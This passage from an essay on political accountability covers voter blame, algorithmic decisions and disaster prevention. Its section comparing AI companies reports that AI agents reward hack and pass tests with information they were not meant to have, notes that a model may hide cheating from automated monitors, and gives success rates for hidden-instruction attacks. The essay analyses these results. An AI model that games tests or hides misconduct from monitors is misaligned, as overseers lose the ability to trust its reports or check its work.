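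Thad Dunning and colleagues reached a less encouraging result in *Information, Accountability, and Cumulative Learning* (2019), which reports on the coordinated experiments called Metaketa I. Independent teams planned seven randomized trials in six countries and gave voters information about politicians' performance. Before seeing the data, the teams agreed on how to analyze all the results together, so nobody could publish only the successes. Overall, they found no evidence that typical nonpartisan information campaigns change how people vote.

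Voters' prior beliefs may partly explain this. A report that a politician is mediocre is good news to someone who expected a corrupt one, so voters' reactions could cancel out. But Dunning and colleagues separated good news from bad, and neither had a clear effect on average.

Differences between the audits and the campaigns seem a better explanation. Federal auditors carried more authority than a leaflet from a group that voters may never have heard of. It is also easier to blame a mayor for corruption than for a poor school or a bad road. A visitor informs one household at a time, but a radio broadcast reaches a whole town at once, so listeners know that their neighbors have heard the same thing and can talk about it. No single trial has tested these explanations against one another. The Brazilian study, which covers one program and one election, may also have found an unusually large effect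 by chance.

*Which Comparison Counts?* (2026) suggests that the lack of a benchmark may be part of the problem. A voter who learns that a mayor left 15 percent of a budget unspent can't tell whether that is good or bad without knowing what other mayors did. Respondents to a survey in Mexico preferred comparisons with nearby municipalities. This makes sense if luck affects nearby places in the same way, but campaigns can exploit any choice of benchmark, since an incumbent can usually find somewhere that did worse.

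### Comparing AI companies

AI companies should in some ways be easier to compare than governors, because researchers can give every company's system the same test. In early December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan published a tracker covering 17 such tests. One measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least across the test's 25 scenarios, in 0.8 percent of runs, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1 percent. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports rates of 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

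All the companies faced the same scenarios, so a harder test would have hurt all of their results, and a gap between 0.8 and 62.8 percent is far too wide to be due to luck. Anyone deciding whether a company's management takes this problem seriously now has better evidence than voters usually have about a governor.

The ranking depends on the test, however. When attackers hid malicious instructions in material an AI system was processing, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon did best, with attackers succeeding within 15 attempts 2.3 and 2.5 percent of the time. Google has the safest models on this measure and one of the worst on the cheating measure. The cheating score belongs to an older model, so anyone comparing companies fairly would also have to decide which of their products to count.

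Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, hopes that the tracker will start a "race to the top". Besley and Case's results somewhat support this hope, since governors seem to have kept their taxes in line with their neighbors'. But a company can also raise its score by training its models on similar tests. Gray Swan warns that models often learn to cheat because their training rewards them for passing a check, whether or not they did the work. Managers have a similar incentive when customers and politicians judge them by a test score. Testers can make it harder to train for the test by keeping some scenarios secret and replacing them often.

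The measurements have their own weaknesses. NIST, the US government's standards institute, has found AI agents passing tests by using information they were not meant to have, which makes them look more capable than they are. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) treats its figures for cheating as lower bounds because its automated monitor can miss some cases. Missed cases could also distort a ranking, since a model that hides its cheating well would look more honest than one that cheats openly.

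There are also only a few leading companies. That alone would not ruin the method, since comparing with four others already gives most of the benefit in the table above. A more serious problem is that the companies may share the same faults. Subtraction removes everything they have in common, including any carelessness. In Besley and Case's model, a bad official survives if the neighbor is equally bad. Likewise, AI companies that all release their systems too early would look normal next to one another.

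Voters and regulators therefore also need an absolute standard. Gray Swan says the cheating rate to aim for is very close to zero, because agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day. If an agent met 20 such opportunities a day and cheated independently on each with a probability of 0.8 percent, it would cheat at least once on about 15 percent of days. At 4.1 percent, it would do so on about 57 percent of days. A hospital might not want either system to handle its records, even though the first is clearly better.

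### Comparing governments on AI

Voters could also compare their government's AI rules with those of other countries, for example on whether companies must report accidents or let outsiders test their systems. A government chooses its rules directly, as it does its taxes, so luck plays little part. But strict rules are not a good result in themselves, and judging by results is difficult because harm from AI crosses borders.

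Suppose one country regulates AI strictly and its neighbor hardly at all. Criminals use a system built in the lax country to steal $1 billion in each. Voters in either country who subtract the other's losses from their own get zero and conclude that their government did as well as could be expected. That may be fair to the strict government, but the lax government's decisions made the thefts possible, and its voters have mistaken its failure for bad luck that struck everybody. For the same reason, comparison is likely to be too generous to governments of the countries where the largest AI companies are based, because their policies affect everyone else.

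Comparison works better for harms that stay local. Researchers can, for example, compare counties with and without data centers. The remaining problem with test scores is that they don't directly measure what happens to the public. If a company's agents cheat on 0.8 percent of a billion tasks, they cheat 8 million times. A rival's agents that cheat on 4.1 percent of a tenth as many tasks do so about 4 million times. The first company would rank higher on the tracker, but the public would encounter its failures about twice as often.

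## Whom the public blames when many people share responsibility

Comparing governors makes sense only if they had some power over the result, and they usually share that power with others, as with the electricity bill. A voter who can't tell who contributed what may punish the wrong official, or give up and punish nobody.

### Clarity of responsibility

Political scientists use the term "clarity of responsibility" for how easily voters can see which office or party made a decision. Powell and Whitten (1993) used the idea in *A Cross-National Analysis of Economic Voting* to explain why growth, inflation and unemployment affected governments' popularity within many countries but had only weak and inconsistent effects in studies that compared countries. They analyzed 102 elections in 19 industrialized democracies and concluded that the economy matters more to how people vote where voters can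 see who is in charge of it.

*Divided We Fall* (2009), a study of opposition parties, describes a measure of how easily voters can see who is responsible. Responsibility is harder to see when the governing parties' legislators don't vote together, opposition parties chair committees, the opposition is strong in a second chamber, the government lacks a majority, or several parties share the cabinet. The measure counted responsibility as clear in Britain and Canada and unclear in Italy and the Netherlands. A British voter unhappy about unemployment in the 1980s needed to know only that the Conservatives were in office, whereas an Italian voter had to divide the blame among the coalition parties.

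The evidence that economic voting is stronger when responsibility is clear is weaker than its fame suggests. Raymond Duch and Randolph Stevenson, quoted in *Divided We Fall*, called the evidence from national election results "fragile". Part of the trouble is that most researchers split elections by whether responsibility is clear and analyze each group separately. Suppose a point of economic growth raises the government's vote share by 1 point in the clear group and 0.5 in the unclear group, each with a standard error of 0.4. Only the first figure is statistically significant, but the difference between them is 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.57, which could easily be chance.

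Dassonneville and Lewis-Beck (2017), in *Rules, institutions and the economic vote*, avoided the problem by analyzing many elections together. They saw some signs of a difference between countries where responsibility is clear and countries where it is unclear, but neither the formal rules nor the way parties shared power significantly changed how much growth affected the vote.

Voters may also cope with shared power better than Powell and Whitten's argument implies. Tyler Steelman summarizes seven surveys that David Fortunato and colleagues ran in five European countries. Respondents judged a party's influence by whether it was in the cabinet, whether it held the prime minister's office and how many seats it had. These shortcuts are quick and generally accurate. Voters have no similar shortcuts for judging an AI company's influence, since it has no seats in parliament.

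Voters who know whom to blame still need a party that could replace the government. *Divided We Fall* examined 145 elections in 17 parliamentary democracies from 1965 to 1997 and found that unemployment was more strongly linked to the government's vote when there were fewer opposition parties. In Japan, the second-largest opposition party merged into the largest before the 2003 general election. The enlarged party went from 137 seats to 177, while the ruling party lost ten and the two small left-wing parties lost more than half of theirs. Countries with coalition governments often have divided oppositions too, so some of what looks like confusion about responsibility may be the lack of a party that could take over.

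### Mistakes about who does what

Bryan Caplan, Eric Crampton, Wayne Grove and Ilya Somin (2013), in *Systematically Biased Beliefs about Political Influence*, asked members of the public and political experts how much influence officials and institutions had over various outcomes. The two groups often gave very different answers. The public usually overestimated officials' influence but underestimated it in some important cases. The experts may be wrong on some questions too, but if they are mostly right, voters punish some officials for other people's decisions, and the people who made those decisions escape blame.

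In *Attribution Errors in Federalist Systems* (2017), Michael Sances found that some voters punish the president for local tax increases, though presidents have no say in them. So even with taxes, which are easy to judge, some people blame the wrong office.

Voters can also fail to connect a service with any politician. In *Why We Can't Have Nice Things (in American Cities)*, a draft book on local government, de Benedictis-Kessner (2025) matched Boston transit riders' fare-card records to train arrival times to measure how late each rider's latest trip had been, then compared the delays with the riders' answers to a March 2015 survey. Riders noticed the delays. A delay twice as long lowered satisfaction with the trip by about 3 points on a 100-point scale but had almost no effect on approval of the rider's mayor.

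This doesn't prove that riders were confused. Only 197 of them gave usable answers about the mayor, so the data can't rule out an effect nearly as large as the one on satisfaction. Riders who didn't blame the mayor may also have been right, because one late train is weak evidence about a mayor, and mayors have only a small part in running Boston's trains. The state's governor and transportation secretary choose the general manager, the federal government supplies much of the money, and a private company operates the commuter lines.

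In the Harvard Gazette interview *Has the T hit bottom?* (2022), de Benedictis-Kessner complained that transit riders often blame the wrong officials and so can't punish or reward the right ones at the ballot box. The interviewer pointed out that the transit authority had gone through nine general managers since 2010 without solving its problems. De Benedictis-Kessner traced part of the trouble to a generation of underfunding and to years of understaffing and low pay. If he is right, repeatedly replacing the manager did little good because the state legislators who set the budget kept their seats.

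Researchers disagree about which politicians Indian voters punish for bad weather. Cole and colleagues, as described earlier, found that state governments' candidates lost votes after bad rain while opposition incumbents gained. *Barking Up the Wrong Tree* instead reports that opposition incumbents suffered major losses after a bad monsoon, while incumbents from the party of the prime minister or the state's chief minister lost nothing. It covers about 4,000 state constituencies from 1977 to 2007 and measures droughts and floods from monthly rainfall and evaporation.

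The two studies share more than 20 years of elections, so a change in voters' behavior can't explain why they disagree. They differ in how they measure weather and define a politician's side, and the result seems to depend on such choices. If *Barking Up the Wrong Tree* is right, voters punished the politicians with the least access to relief money. That is unfair to those politicians, but it could be sensible for a farmer who wants a better-connected representative before the next drought.

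### How party loyalty directs blame

Many voters assign blame according to party loyalty. Tilley and Hobolt, in *Is the Government to Blame?* (2011), used survey experiments to test whether loyal voters deny that things went badly, or admit it but deny that their party was responsible. Loyalty influenced both judgments, but it had more effect on whom voters held responsible. Marsh and Tilley (2010), in *The Attribution of Credit and Blame to Governments*, found the same pattern in surveys that followed British and Irish voters over several years. Voters did not blame parties they favored for failures or credit parties they disliked for successes.

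In *Attributing Blame* (2008), Neil Malhotra and Alexander Kuo asked Americans to rank seven officials by how much blame each deserved for the deaths and damage in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Respondents who were told the officials' parties put more blame on those from the other party. Others were told the officials' job titles, and this information about responsibilities led to more principled judgments.

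The usual explanation for partisan blame is that people protect their own side. *Ambiguous Attribution* (Alonso, Martinez-Bravo and colleagues, 2026) shows that it can also come from sound reasoning by people who don't know who is responsible. Suppose party A runs a region, party B runs the central government, and hospitals are good only if the government running them is competent. A voter thinks there is an 80 percent chance that A is competent and a 40 percent chance that B is, but has no idea which government runs the hospitals.

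If the hospitals turn out to be bad, the voter should conclude that B is three times as likely as A to be in charge, because B had a 60 percent chance of being incompetent and A had 20. The chance that A is competent falls from 80 to 60 percent, and the chance that B is competent falls from 40 to 10. A's lead grows from 40 points to 50, even though A may have been running the hospitals. A voter with the opposite opinions would draw the opposite conclusion from the same hospitals, and neither would have reasoned badly. If the voter had known that A was in charge, the chance that A is competent would have fallen to zero.

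Alonso and colleagues found this pattern in a survey about public healthcare. People who rated their healthcare well credited the level of government that their preferred party ran, and people who rated it badly blamed the other level. The pattern disappeared where one party ran both levels. When the researchers told people the official quality of their healthcare, their views shifted in the partisan direction, as the model predicts. So when people don't know who is responsible, better information about results can drive partisans further apart.

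Voters who learn which government provides a service may still judge the service along party lines. Capezzone, Conzo and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is to Blame (or Praise)?*, surveyed a representative sample of 5,000 Italians, many of whom were wrong about whether local, regional or central government provided a service. The researchers corrected some of these respondents, chosen at random. Those who learned that a government on their own political side provided the service rated it higher.

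At least some of the change in ratings must come from something other than careful inference. Respondents who had already named the right government also gave higher ratings once the researchers confirmed their answer, especially if they did not support that government. A defender of rational voters could still argue that someone unsure how good a service is should think better of it after learning that a trusted party runs it.

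Americans may not know whether to blame their state or the federal government for a harmful chatbot, because both make AI policy. When different parties run the two governments, each party's supporters can blame the one run by the other party.

### Someone has to do the blaming

Achen and Bartels argue that a government loses votes over hardship only after someone has blamed the government for it. De Benedictis-Kessner tested a small version of this idea with an experiment in later surveys of Boston riders, in the summer and fall of 2015.

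All the riders in the experiment read several paragraphs of facts from real press releases and news articles. Some read about how local governments help to fund and control the transit system, and the rest read about how weather disrupts trains. Riders who read about the weather approved of their mayors equally whether or not their trains had been late. Among those who read about local government, a delay twice as long lowered approval by about 4 points out of 100. With only 275 riders in the analysis, this result just about reaches the usual standard of statistical significance.

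The result is encouraging if it is right, because a few paragraphs were enough for people to connect a service with a politician. It also shows how easily an interested party could direct the blame. The paragraphs were accurate, but they drew attention to mayors when the system's top manager answers to the governor, and a mayor could have supplied equally accurate paragraphs about the governor.

*Listening to the government* reports an experiment in which British voters received information about policy results from either their national government or European Union officials. Regardless of their prior views of the two, voters responded only to information from the national government. So if a government blames a more distant institution for a failure, information from that institution may do little to correct the claim.

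De Benedictis-Kessner also surveyed state and local government leaders, who thought constituents knew very little about their work. The leaders expected voters to punish failure more harshly and reward success less when responsibilities are clear. Politicians who believe this have nothing to gain from making their responsibilities clearer.

### Officials who follow an algorithm

AI makes responsibility harder to trace because it adds people to each decision. Suppose a state agency wrongly stops a family's food benefits after an AI system flags the family for fraud. One company trained the underlying model, and another built the fraud detector from it. The agency chose to use the detector, a caseworker accepted the flag, and a regulator had never required anyone to test such systems. In AI policy, the companies are called developers, the agency a deployer and the caseworker a user. The political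 theorist Dennis Thompson named this difficulty "the problem of many hands" in 1980. When many people contribute to a harm, each can blame the others, and perhaps no one's part seems bad enough to punish.

Ethicists and legal scholars have worried that algorithms will let officials escape blame. An official who follows a system's advice can say that the computer got it wrong, while one who wrongly overrules it has no excuse. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024) tested both parts of this argument in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*.

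In their story, a judge gives probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then causes another drunken crash and kills a pedestrian. Some of the 2,765 Americans in their first study read that the judge decided alone. Others read that the judge had advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both, and either followed it or went against it. Respondents then rated how much blame each party deserved.

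Respondents blamed a judge who had followed the algorithm more than one who had decided alone, by 9 points on a 100-point scale. They blamed a judge who had overruled it 6 points more than one who had decided alone. Respondents also blamed the algorithm when its advice was wrong, but this did not reduce the blame they put on the judge. Whether the advice came from a machine or a person made no significant difference.

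These effects are small, and respondents were no less likely to vote for the judge. In a second study with 1,423 people, the differences were in the same direction but smaller and not statistically significant. The safest conclusion is that the judge's use of an algorithm hardly changed the blame, which counts against the ethicists' prediction.

The second study also suggested why following the advice doesn't reduce blame. People who thought the judge should have relied more on personal judgment assigned more blame, and this accounted for about two-thirds of the small increase. One respondent said judges "hold the office". When the judge overruled the algorithm, respondents with the most trust in experts assigned about 33 percent more blame than those with the least.

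The experiment covers one kind of mistake by one kind of official. Ozer and colleagues could not test the opposite error, in which a judge jails someone who would have done no harm, because nobody would ever find out it was a mistake. Their respondents also read an account that named everyone involved, whereas voters usually hear about a case from people with an interest in how it looks.

Officials may not know that the public reacts this way. Ozer and colleagues cite research by Albright on bail decisions in Kentucky, where a lenient recommendation from an algorithm made a lenient decision about 50 percent more likely in borderline cases. Albright suggests that judges expect less blame for a mistake if they followed the recommendation. If so, they are deferring to the algorithm for protection that the public doesn't give them.

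### Whom people want to answer for AI

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When artificial intelligence meets accountability*, asked who should answer for AI in the public sector, and to whom. They used nine versions of a story, pairing each of three parties that could answer for the AI (the system itself, its developers or the officials who operate it) with each of three groups that could demand answers (ordinary citizens, political leaders or experts). Respondents thought it more legitimate for a human to answer than for the AI system, and more legitimate for the officials to answer than for the developers. They also thought ordinary citizens had a better claim to demand answers than political leaders or experts.

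Together with the judge experiment, this suggests people look for an official to blame even when a machine was involved. That helps removal-based accountability, because voters can influence officials through the leaders they elect. It puts less pressure on the developer, who is often the only one able to fix the system. For example, an agency can stop using a faulty fraud detector but can't retrain it.

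Replacing the official responsible for an AI system may not end its use, because a successor may have little choice but to keep it. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) point out in *Artificial Intelligence in Government* that governments which hand work to AI may lose the staff who knew how to do it, which makes the decision hard to reverse. In their experiment, British respondents read about AI in tax, welfare or bail decisions. Descriptions of efficiency gains raised trust in government but lowered people's sense of control. Descriptions that mentioned the risk that nobody could understand, reverse or challenge the system's decisions sharply lowered both.

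Companies have reasons to direct attention to users. Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025) argue in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* that companies do this through warnings. OpenAI's chatbot tells users that it "can make mistakes" and that they should check important information. The companion app Character.ai reminds people that they are not talking to a real person. Maitra and colleagues accept that some users bear responsibility, such as lawyers who cite invented cases in court, but object that warnings shift the burden from the product's designers to its users. Their opinion piece offers no evidence that the warnings change whom people blame. In the judge experiment, blaming an additional party did not reduce the blame placed on the others, so a warning might fail to protect the company.

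### When one company's failure counts against all of them

People may also blame AI in general for one system's failure. *Algorithmic Transference* (Chiara Longoni, Luca Cian and Ellie Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments with 3,724 participants. Participants learned that an AI system or a person had failed at government work, such as allocating benefits, and then judged how likely another system or person was to fail. They generalized more from the AI's failure than from the person's because they saw AI systems as more alike than people.

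Aikaterina Manoli, Janet Pauketat and Jacy Reese Anthis found something similar for immoral conduct in *The AI Double Standard*. In their first experiment, with 720 people, bad behavior by one assistant lowered opinions of all such assistants, with no significant difference between chatbots and humans. In the second, with 684 people, the researchers gave the wrongdoer a name, and people still held one AI's behavior against other AIs but no longer did the same with humans.

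Some of this generalizing is reasonable. Developers train their models with similar methods, and many products share an underlying model, so a failure in one system is evidence about others. But Gray Swan's cheating rates vary too widely across systems for one to represent the rest.

If the public can't tell AI companies apart, a careful company may gain little from its care. Suppose five companies have equal numbers of customers. A careless company has a 10 percent chance of a serious failure each year, and a careful one has a 2 percent chance. Each failure drives away 40 customers. If people can tell the companies apart, all 40 leave the company that failed and move in equal numbers to its four rivals. If people judge all AI alike, 8 customers leave each of the five companies and stop using AI.

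| Customers per company | People tell companies apart | People judge all AI alike |
|---|---|---|
| Change for the company that failed | −40 | −8 |
| Change for each rival | +10 | −8 |
| Expected yearly gain from being careful alone | 3.2 | 0.64 |
| Expected yearly gain if all five are careful | 0 | 3.2 |

Suppose care costs a company as much as losing two customers a year. If the public can tell five companies apart, each will pay for care, because it would save that company 3.2 customers a year. If the public can't tell them apart, each company's care would save it only 0.64 customers, so none will pay, although all five would be better off if they all did. They then have a reason to want a common standard and someone to enforce it.

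After the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in 1979, American nuclear power companies realized that an accident at any one of them could ruin them all. That year they set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) is a history of the institute.

The table is based on the assumption that a failure produces a fixed amount of anger, so any anger at rivals reduces the anger at the company that failed. The experiments on generalizing don't show this. They measure how far suspicion spreads to other systems, and the offender may lose just as many customers as before. If the failing company still loses 40 customers and each rival also loses 8, being careful alone is worth 3.2 customers again. The careful company would still have a reason to avoid its own failures, but it could not protect itself from its rivals' failures and would no longer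 attract their customers when they failed.

Governments could also be blamed for AI failures they did not cause. A governor who has every AI system tested before a state agency uses it may lose support when an untested one fails in another state, and will find it hard to convince voters that the tests made any difference.

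## Why prevention earns little credit

Those who govern AI may get no credit for tests that stop a failure, because voters never see what the tests prevented. People who get a check after a flood know who sent it, but when a levee holds back a storm, hardly anyone knows which houses would otherwise have flooded. Healy and Malhotra used American elections to find out whether voters reward disaster preparation anyway.

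### Votes for relief, none for preparedness

They compared votes for president in about 3,100 counties in the five elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending over the three years before each election, and divided that spending into relief and preparedness. Relief included payments to farmers for ruined crops and grants for clearing debris. Preparedness included flood control, earthquake planning and training for emergency managers.

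Places that often suffer disasters may vote differently, so the researchers tested whether the president's party did better in a county when that county received more than usual, after allowing for disaster damage, the national swing and the party's previous result there. Their margins of error also allow for whole states swinging together, unlike those in the shark study.

Raising disaster relief spending from $1 to $10 a person gained the president's party about 0.8 percentage points in the county, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending won no extra votes. Its estimated effect was slightly below zero, and the top of the margin of error was less than a sixth of the effect of relief.

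Healy and Malhotra found that only relief paid directly to recipients such as farmers and families won votes, while grants to local governments for things like debris removal did not. This may partly explain why preparedness earns less credit than relief, since preparedness money mostly goes to things that a whole community shares. But only 0.4 percent of it went to individuals, too little to tell whether voters would reward preparedness money paid directly to them.

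Voters might also be unsure which president deserves the credit for a project. If so, projects that began and ended within one presidential term should have earned more votes, but they didn't. Bigger projects didn't earn more votes either. The study had no measure of news coverage, so it couldn't test whether voters had never heard of the spending.

Federal spending shifted as these incentives would suggest. Relief spending rose from $5 a person in the three years before the 1988 election to $68 before the 2004 election, adjusted for inflation. Preparedness spending fell from $1.41 to $0.53, excluding grants to fire departments that mostly concerned terrorism. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) said that after the Loma Prieta earthquake and Hurricane Andrew, critics had focused on the government's failure to help victims.

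French mayors seem to face similar incentives. Morvan and Paty (2023), in *Natural disasters and voter gratitude*, found that disasters reduced mayors' chances of re-election. Prevention plans significantly limited the damage to town budgets, but voters did not reward mayors for them.

### What a dollar of preparedness buys

Healy and Malhotra estimate that $1 spent on disaster preparedness prevents about $15 in damage, which suggests that voters are wrong to ignore it.

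1. They compared the damage in each county with preparedness spending there over the previous two election cycles. One percent more spending went with 0.105 percent less damage.
2. Damage across the country averaged $47 billion in the three years before each of the 1996, 2000 and 2004 elections, so 0.105 percent of it is about $49 million. One percent of two cycles' preparedness spending is $6.7 million. Each dollar therefore prevented about $7.40 of damage in a single cycle.
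3. A levee lasts longer than one cycle, but it wears out, and money saved later is worth less than money today. They assumed 4 percent interest and 6 percent wear a year, with four years from one cycle to the next. The first cycle's savings are then worth about $5 today, the next cycle's $3.40 and the one after that $2.30. All the later cycles bring the total to about $15.

The figure is much less exact than it sounds, because the margin of error in the first step alone would allow a total from about $3 to $27. It is also an average over past projects, and if the government does the most urgent ones first, the next dollar will buy less. But even $3 would be a good return, so the case for more preparedness doesn't depend on the exact number. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* cites expert estimates of $4 to $15.

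If additional spending on prevention were as effective per dollar as existing spending, an extra $1 per person before the 2000 election would have cost $291 million and left Americans about $4 billion better off. The government would still have spent more than ten times as much on relief as on prevention.

### Do voters dislike prevention?

Healy and Malhotra concluded that voters "seem interested only in the cure". In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) objected that election returns can't show what people want, so they surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69 percent wanted the government to put disaster prevention ahead of relief and 20 percent wanted the reverse. Majorities of Republicans and of people with little trust in government also preferred prevention.

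People may say they favor prevention only because it sounds responsible. To check for this, the researchers asked respondents what came to mind about disaster spending before mentioning either policy. Thirty percent brought up prevention and 33 percent brought up relief. Respondents also read arguments for both sides. The opposing arguments reduced support for each priority by a similar, modest amount, and prevention stayed well ahead.

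Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes*, asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. The median respondent gave 48 percent to preparedness. They stress that this is less than half. Gilens and colleagues interpret the same number as mass support for preparedness, because it is far above the share the government spends. The second interpretation seems better, since federal relief spending from 1985 to 2010 was about thirty times preparedness spending.

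A lack of information explains part of the remaining reluctance to fund preparedness. Bechtel and Mannino told a third of their respondents that, according to experts, more preparedness could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. This group allocated about $5 million more to preparedness than people who read nothing about it, who allocated $44 million on average. That increase is small given the size of the savings described. Respondents who had lived through a disaster were no more willing to pay for preparedness than those who had not.

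*Prevention or relief* (2026), an experiment on disaster policies, also suggests that people do not dislike prevention. Participants did not support relief more than prevention, and they preferred prevention when the citizens who would benefit were uncooperative.

### Liking prevention and rewarding it

People can like prevention without rewarding an incumbent for it. Voters reward it only if they know what the incumbent did, believe it helped, care about it more than their other reasons for choosing a candidate, and expect less of the challenger. If both candidates promise to repair the levees, even a voter who cares only about levees has no reason to prefer the incumbent.

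To test whether voters reward prevention, Gilens and colleagues asked respondents to imagine a governor seeking re-election. Raising spending on prevention, with higher taxes and cuts elsewhere to pay for it, improved the governor's support 3.3 times as much as raising spending on relief. But respondents knew almost nothing else about the governor except whether they had voted for the same person last time. The experiment therefore suggests what voters might do if they knew about prevention spending and had little else to consider. The elections Healy and Malhotra studied suggest how voters behave when most of them lack that information.

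Referendums come closer to real behavior. Gilens and colleagues found 12 state ballot measures on disaster preparedness between 1990 and 2022. Legislatures had put 11 of them on general-election ballots as referendums, and voters approved 82 percent of those, compared with 75 percent of all such referendums. With only 11 cases, one more defeat would have reversed the comparison. Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party*, a summary of the research, treats the referendums as evidence that people vote for candidates who favor prevention. But voters in a referendum aren't choosing a candidate, so the results show only that they will often pay for prevention when asked directly.

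In actual elections, visible protection has had mixed results. After California temporarily stopped insurers from dropping homeowners in areas exposed to wildfire, incumbents gained nothing on average, according to *Voter Responses to Climate Adaptation in High-Risk Communities*. They gained modestly where homeowners had previously suffered little insurance disruption.

Project Impact, a FEMA program of the late 1990s, gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and leaders. Between 1996 and 2000, the Democratic vote shifted 1.9 points more in the party's favor in participating counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, because they couldn't rule out other differences between the counties. The Bush administration canceled the program in February 2001, on the day of an earthquake near Seattle. The program had reportedly helped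 limit the damage from that earthquake.

Officials may also misjudge what voters want. The 2035 Initiative reports research showing that state legislators think the public cares more about relief than preparedness. A legislator who believes this has little reason to advertise prevention, so voters hear less about it.

*Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty 2019) shows that the problem can persist even if voters are fully rational. In its model, voters don't know politicians' motives. They are certain that incumbents spend too little on prevention, yet re-elect them at very high rates and would punish anyone who spent more. For example, some officials might want big prevention budgets so they can steer contracts to friends. If honest officials keep their budgets small to avoid suspicion, a big budget shows that an official is dishonest, and voters are right to remove that official. Gilens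 and colleagues' respondents did not find the risk of misspent money a compelling reason to prefer relief over prevention, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

### What a clean record proves

Most years pass without a disaster even under careless officials, so voters who know nothing about budgets and judge only by results would usually reward careless officials too.

Suppose a careful regulator faces a 1 percent chance of a serious accident each year and a careless one faces 5 percent. The public initially thinks the two kinds are equally likely. The table shows what the public can learn from a four-year term.

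| Record after four years | Careful regulators with this record | Careless regulators with this record | Chance that the regulator is careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| No accident | 96% | 81% | 54% |
| One or more accidents | 4% | 19% | 18% |

A term without an accident raises the public's confidence that a regulator is careful only from 50 to 54 percent, even though a careless regulator is five times as likely to have an accident in any given year. Each accident-free year multiplies the odds that the regulator is careful by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, so the public would need 54 such years to be 90 percent sure.

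An accident is much stronger evidence, since it makes carelessness 82 percent likely. But if the public removes every regulator who has an accident, it will dismiss 4 of every 100 careful regulators and keep 81 of every 100 careless ones. Suppose 200 regulators are evenly divided between careful and careless, and those removed are replaced by newcomers who are also evenly divided. After one term, the number of careful regulators rises from 100 to only about 107.

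The incentive to be careful is also weak. Care raises the chance of an accident-free term by 15 points, from 81 to 96 percent. If the regulator could spend the same money on something visible that raised the chance of keeping the job by 20 points, neglecting safety would be the better career choice. If both accident rates were ten times lower, care would raise the chance of an accident-free term by less than 2 points.

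The head of an AI company can face the same choice. Suppose one company delays a new model for six months of safety testing while four rivals release theirs immediately. If carelessness gives each rival a 5 percent chance of an accident per year, there is about an 81 percent chance that none of them has one in the first year. In that case, the careful company's board sees lost revenue and no difference in safety.

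AI also makes long records less useful. Fifty-four clean years would count as evidence only if the risks stayed the same throughout, but companies replace their models within months. A company's safe record with a system that answered questions is weak evidence about the safety of a new one that can operate computers.

Researchers can learn more than voters because they can combine many records. Fifty careful regulators would have about 2 serious accidents between them in four years, and fifty careless ones about 10. Healy and Malhotra could estimate the value of preparedness because they had data from thousands of counties. Combined records can show that a safety practice works even when one state's record is too short to show whether its regulator is any good.

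### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't, such as when an AI system recommends ten times the right dose of a drug and a nurse notices the mistake. Near misses are more common than disasters, so people can learn more from them in a short time.

Suppose careful regulators average one near miss a year in the industries they oversee and careless ones average two, a much smaller gap than the fivefold gap in accidents. If near misses occur independently at a steady rate, a regulator with four in four years is still 77 percent likely to be careful, and one with eight is 82 percent likely to be careless. If the public kept only regulators with five or fewer near misses over that period, it would keep 79 percent of the careful ones and remove 81 percent of the careless ones.

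All this depends on honest reporting. If careless regulators record only half of their near misses, they will average one a year, the same as careful regulators, and the public won't be able to tell them apart by the count. If they record only a quarter, a low count suggests carelessness, and a regulator with two reports in four years is about 65 percent likely to be careless. Punishing people for high counts gives them a reason to hide near misses, which deprives the public of the information it needs.

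American aviation deals with this problem by separating reports from punishment. Pilots can report mistakes confidentially to a program run by NASA, which doesn't license them, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. AI regulators could copy this arrangement, although it gives the public lessons about the industry rather than a score for each company.

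Deliberate tests also provide frequent evidence, because testers don't have to wait for anyone to report a failure. Gray Swan's cheating rates, for example, show differences between companies that a year without disasters would not. But test failures and near misses matter only if the same carelessness also causes disasters. A company could eliminate thousands of small errors and still be unprepared for a rare one of a different kind. Near misses also increase with use, so a fair comparison needs the rate per task.

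### Judging conduct instead of outcomes

Since the public can learn so little from outcomes, it might do better to judge what officials and companies did. It could ask whether the regulator carried out its required inspections, and whether the company finished its tests before release and acted on the results.

A regulator's conduct can be far more informative than a clean record. Suppose a regulator is equally likely to be careful or careless, and that 90 percent of careful regulators would pass an independent audit, compared with 30 percent of careless ones. Passing one audit makes the regulator 75 percent likely to be careful. Passing two independent audits raises that to 90 percent, which would otherwise take 54 clean years.

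The advantage shrinks if careless regulators learn what auditors look for. If 60 percent of them can pass an audit, passing two makes a regulator only 69 percent likely to be careful. Two auditors who use the same checklist will miss the same things, so the second pass may add almost no information. Officials may also choose the precautions that people notice. Healy and Malhotra contrast neglected levees with airport security after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Voters could see the airport security every time they flew, and it may have received too much attention.

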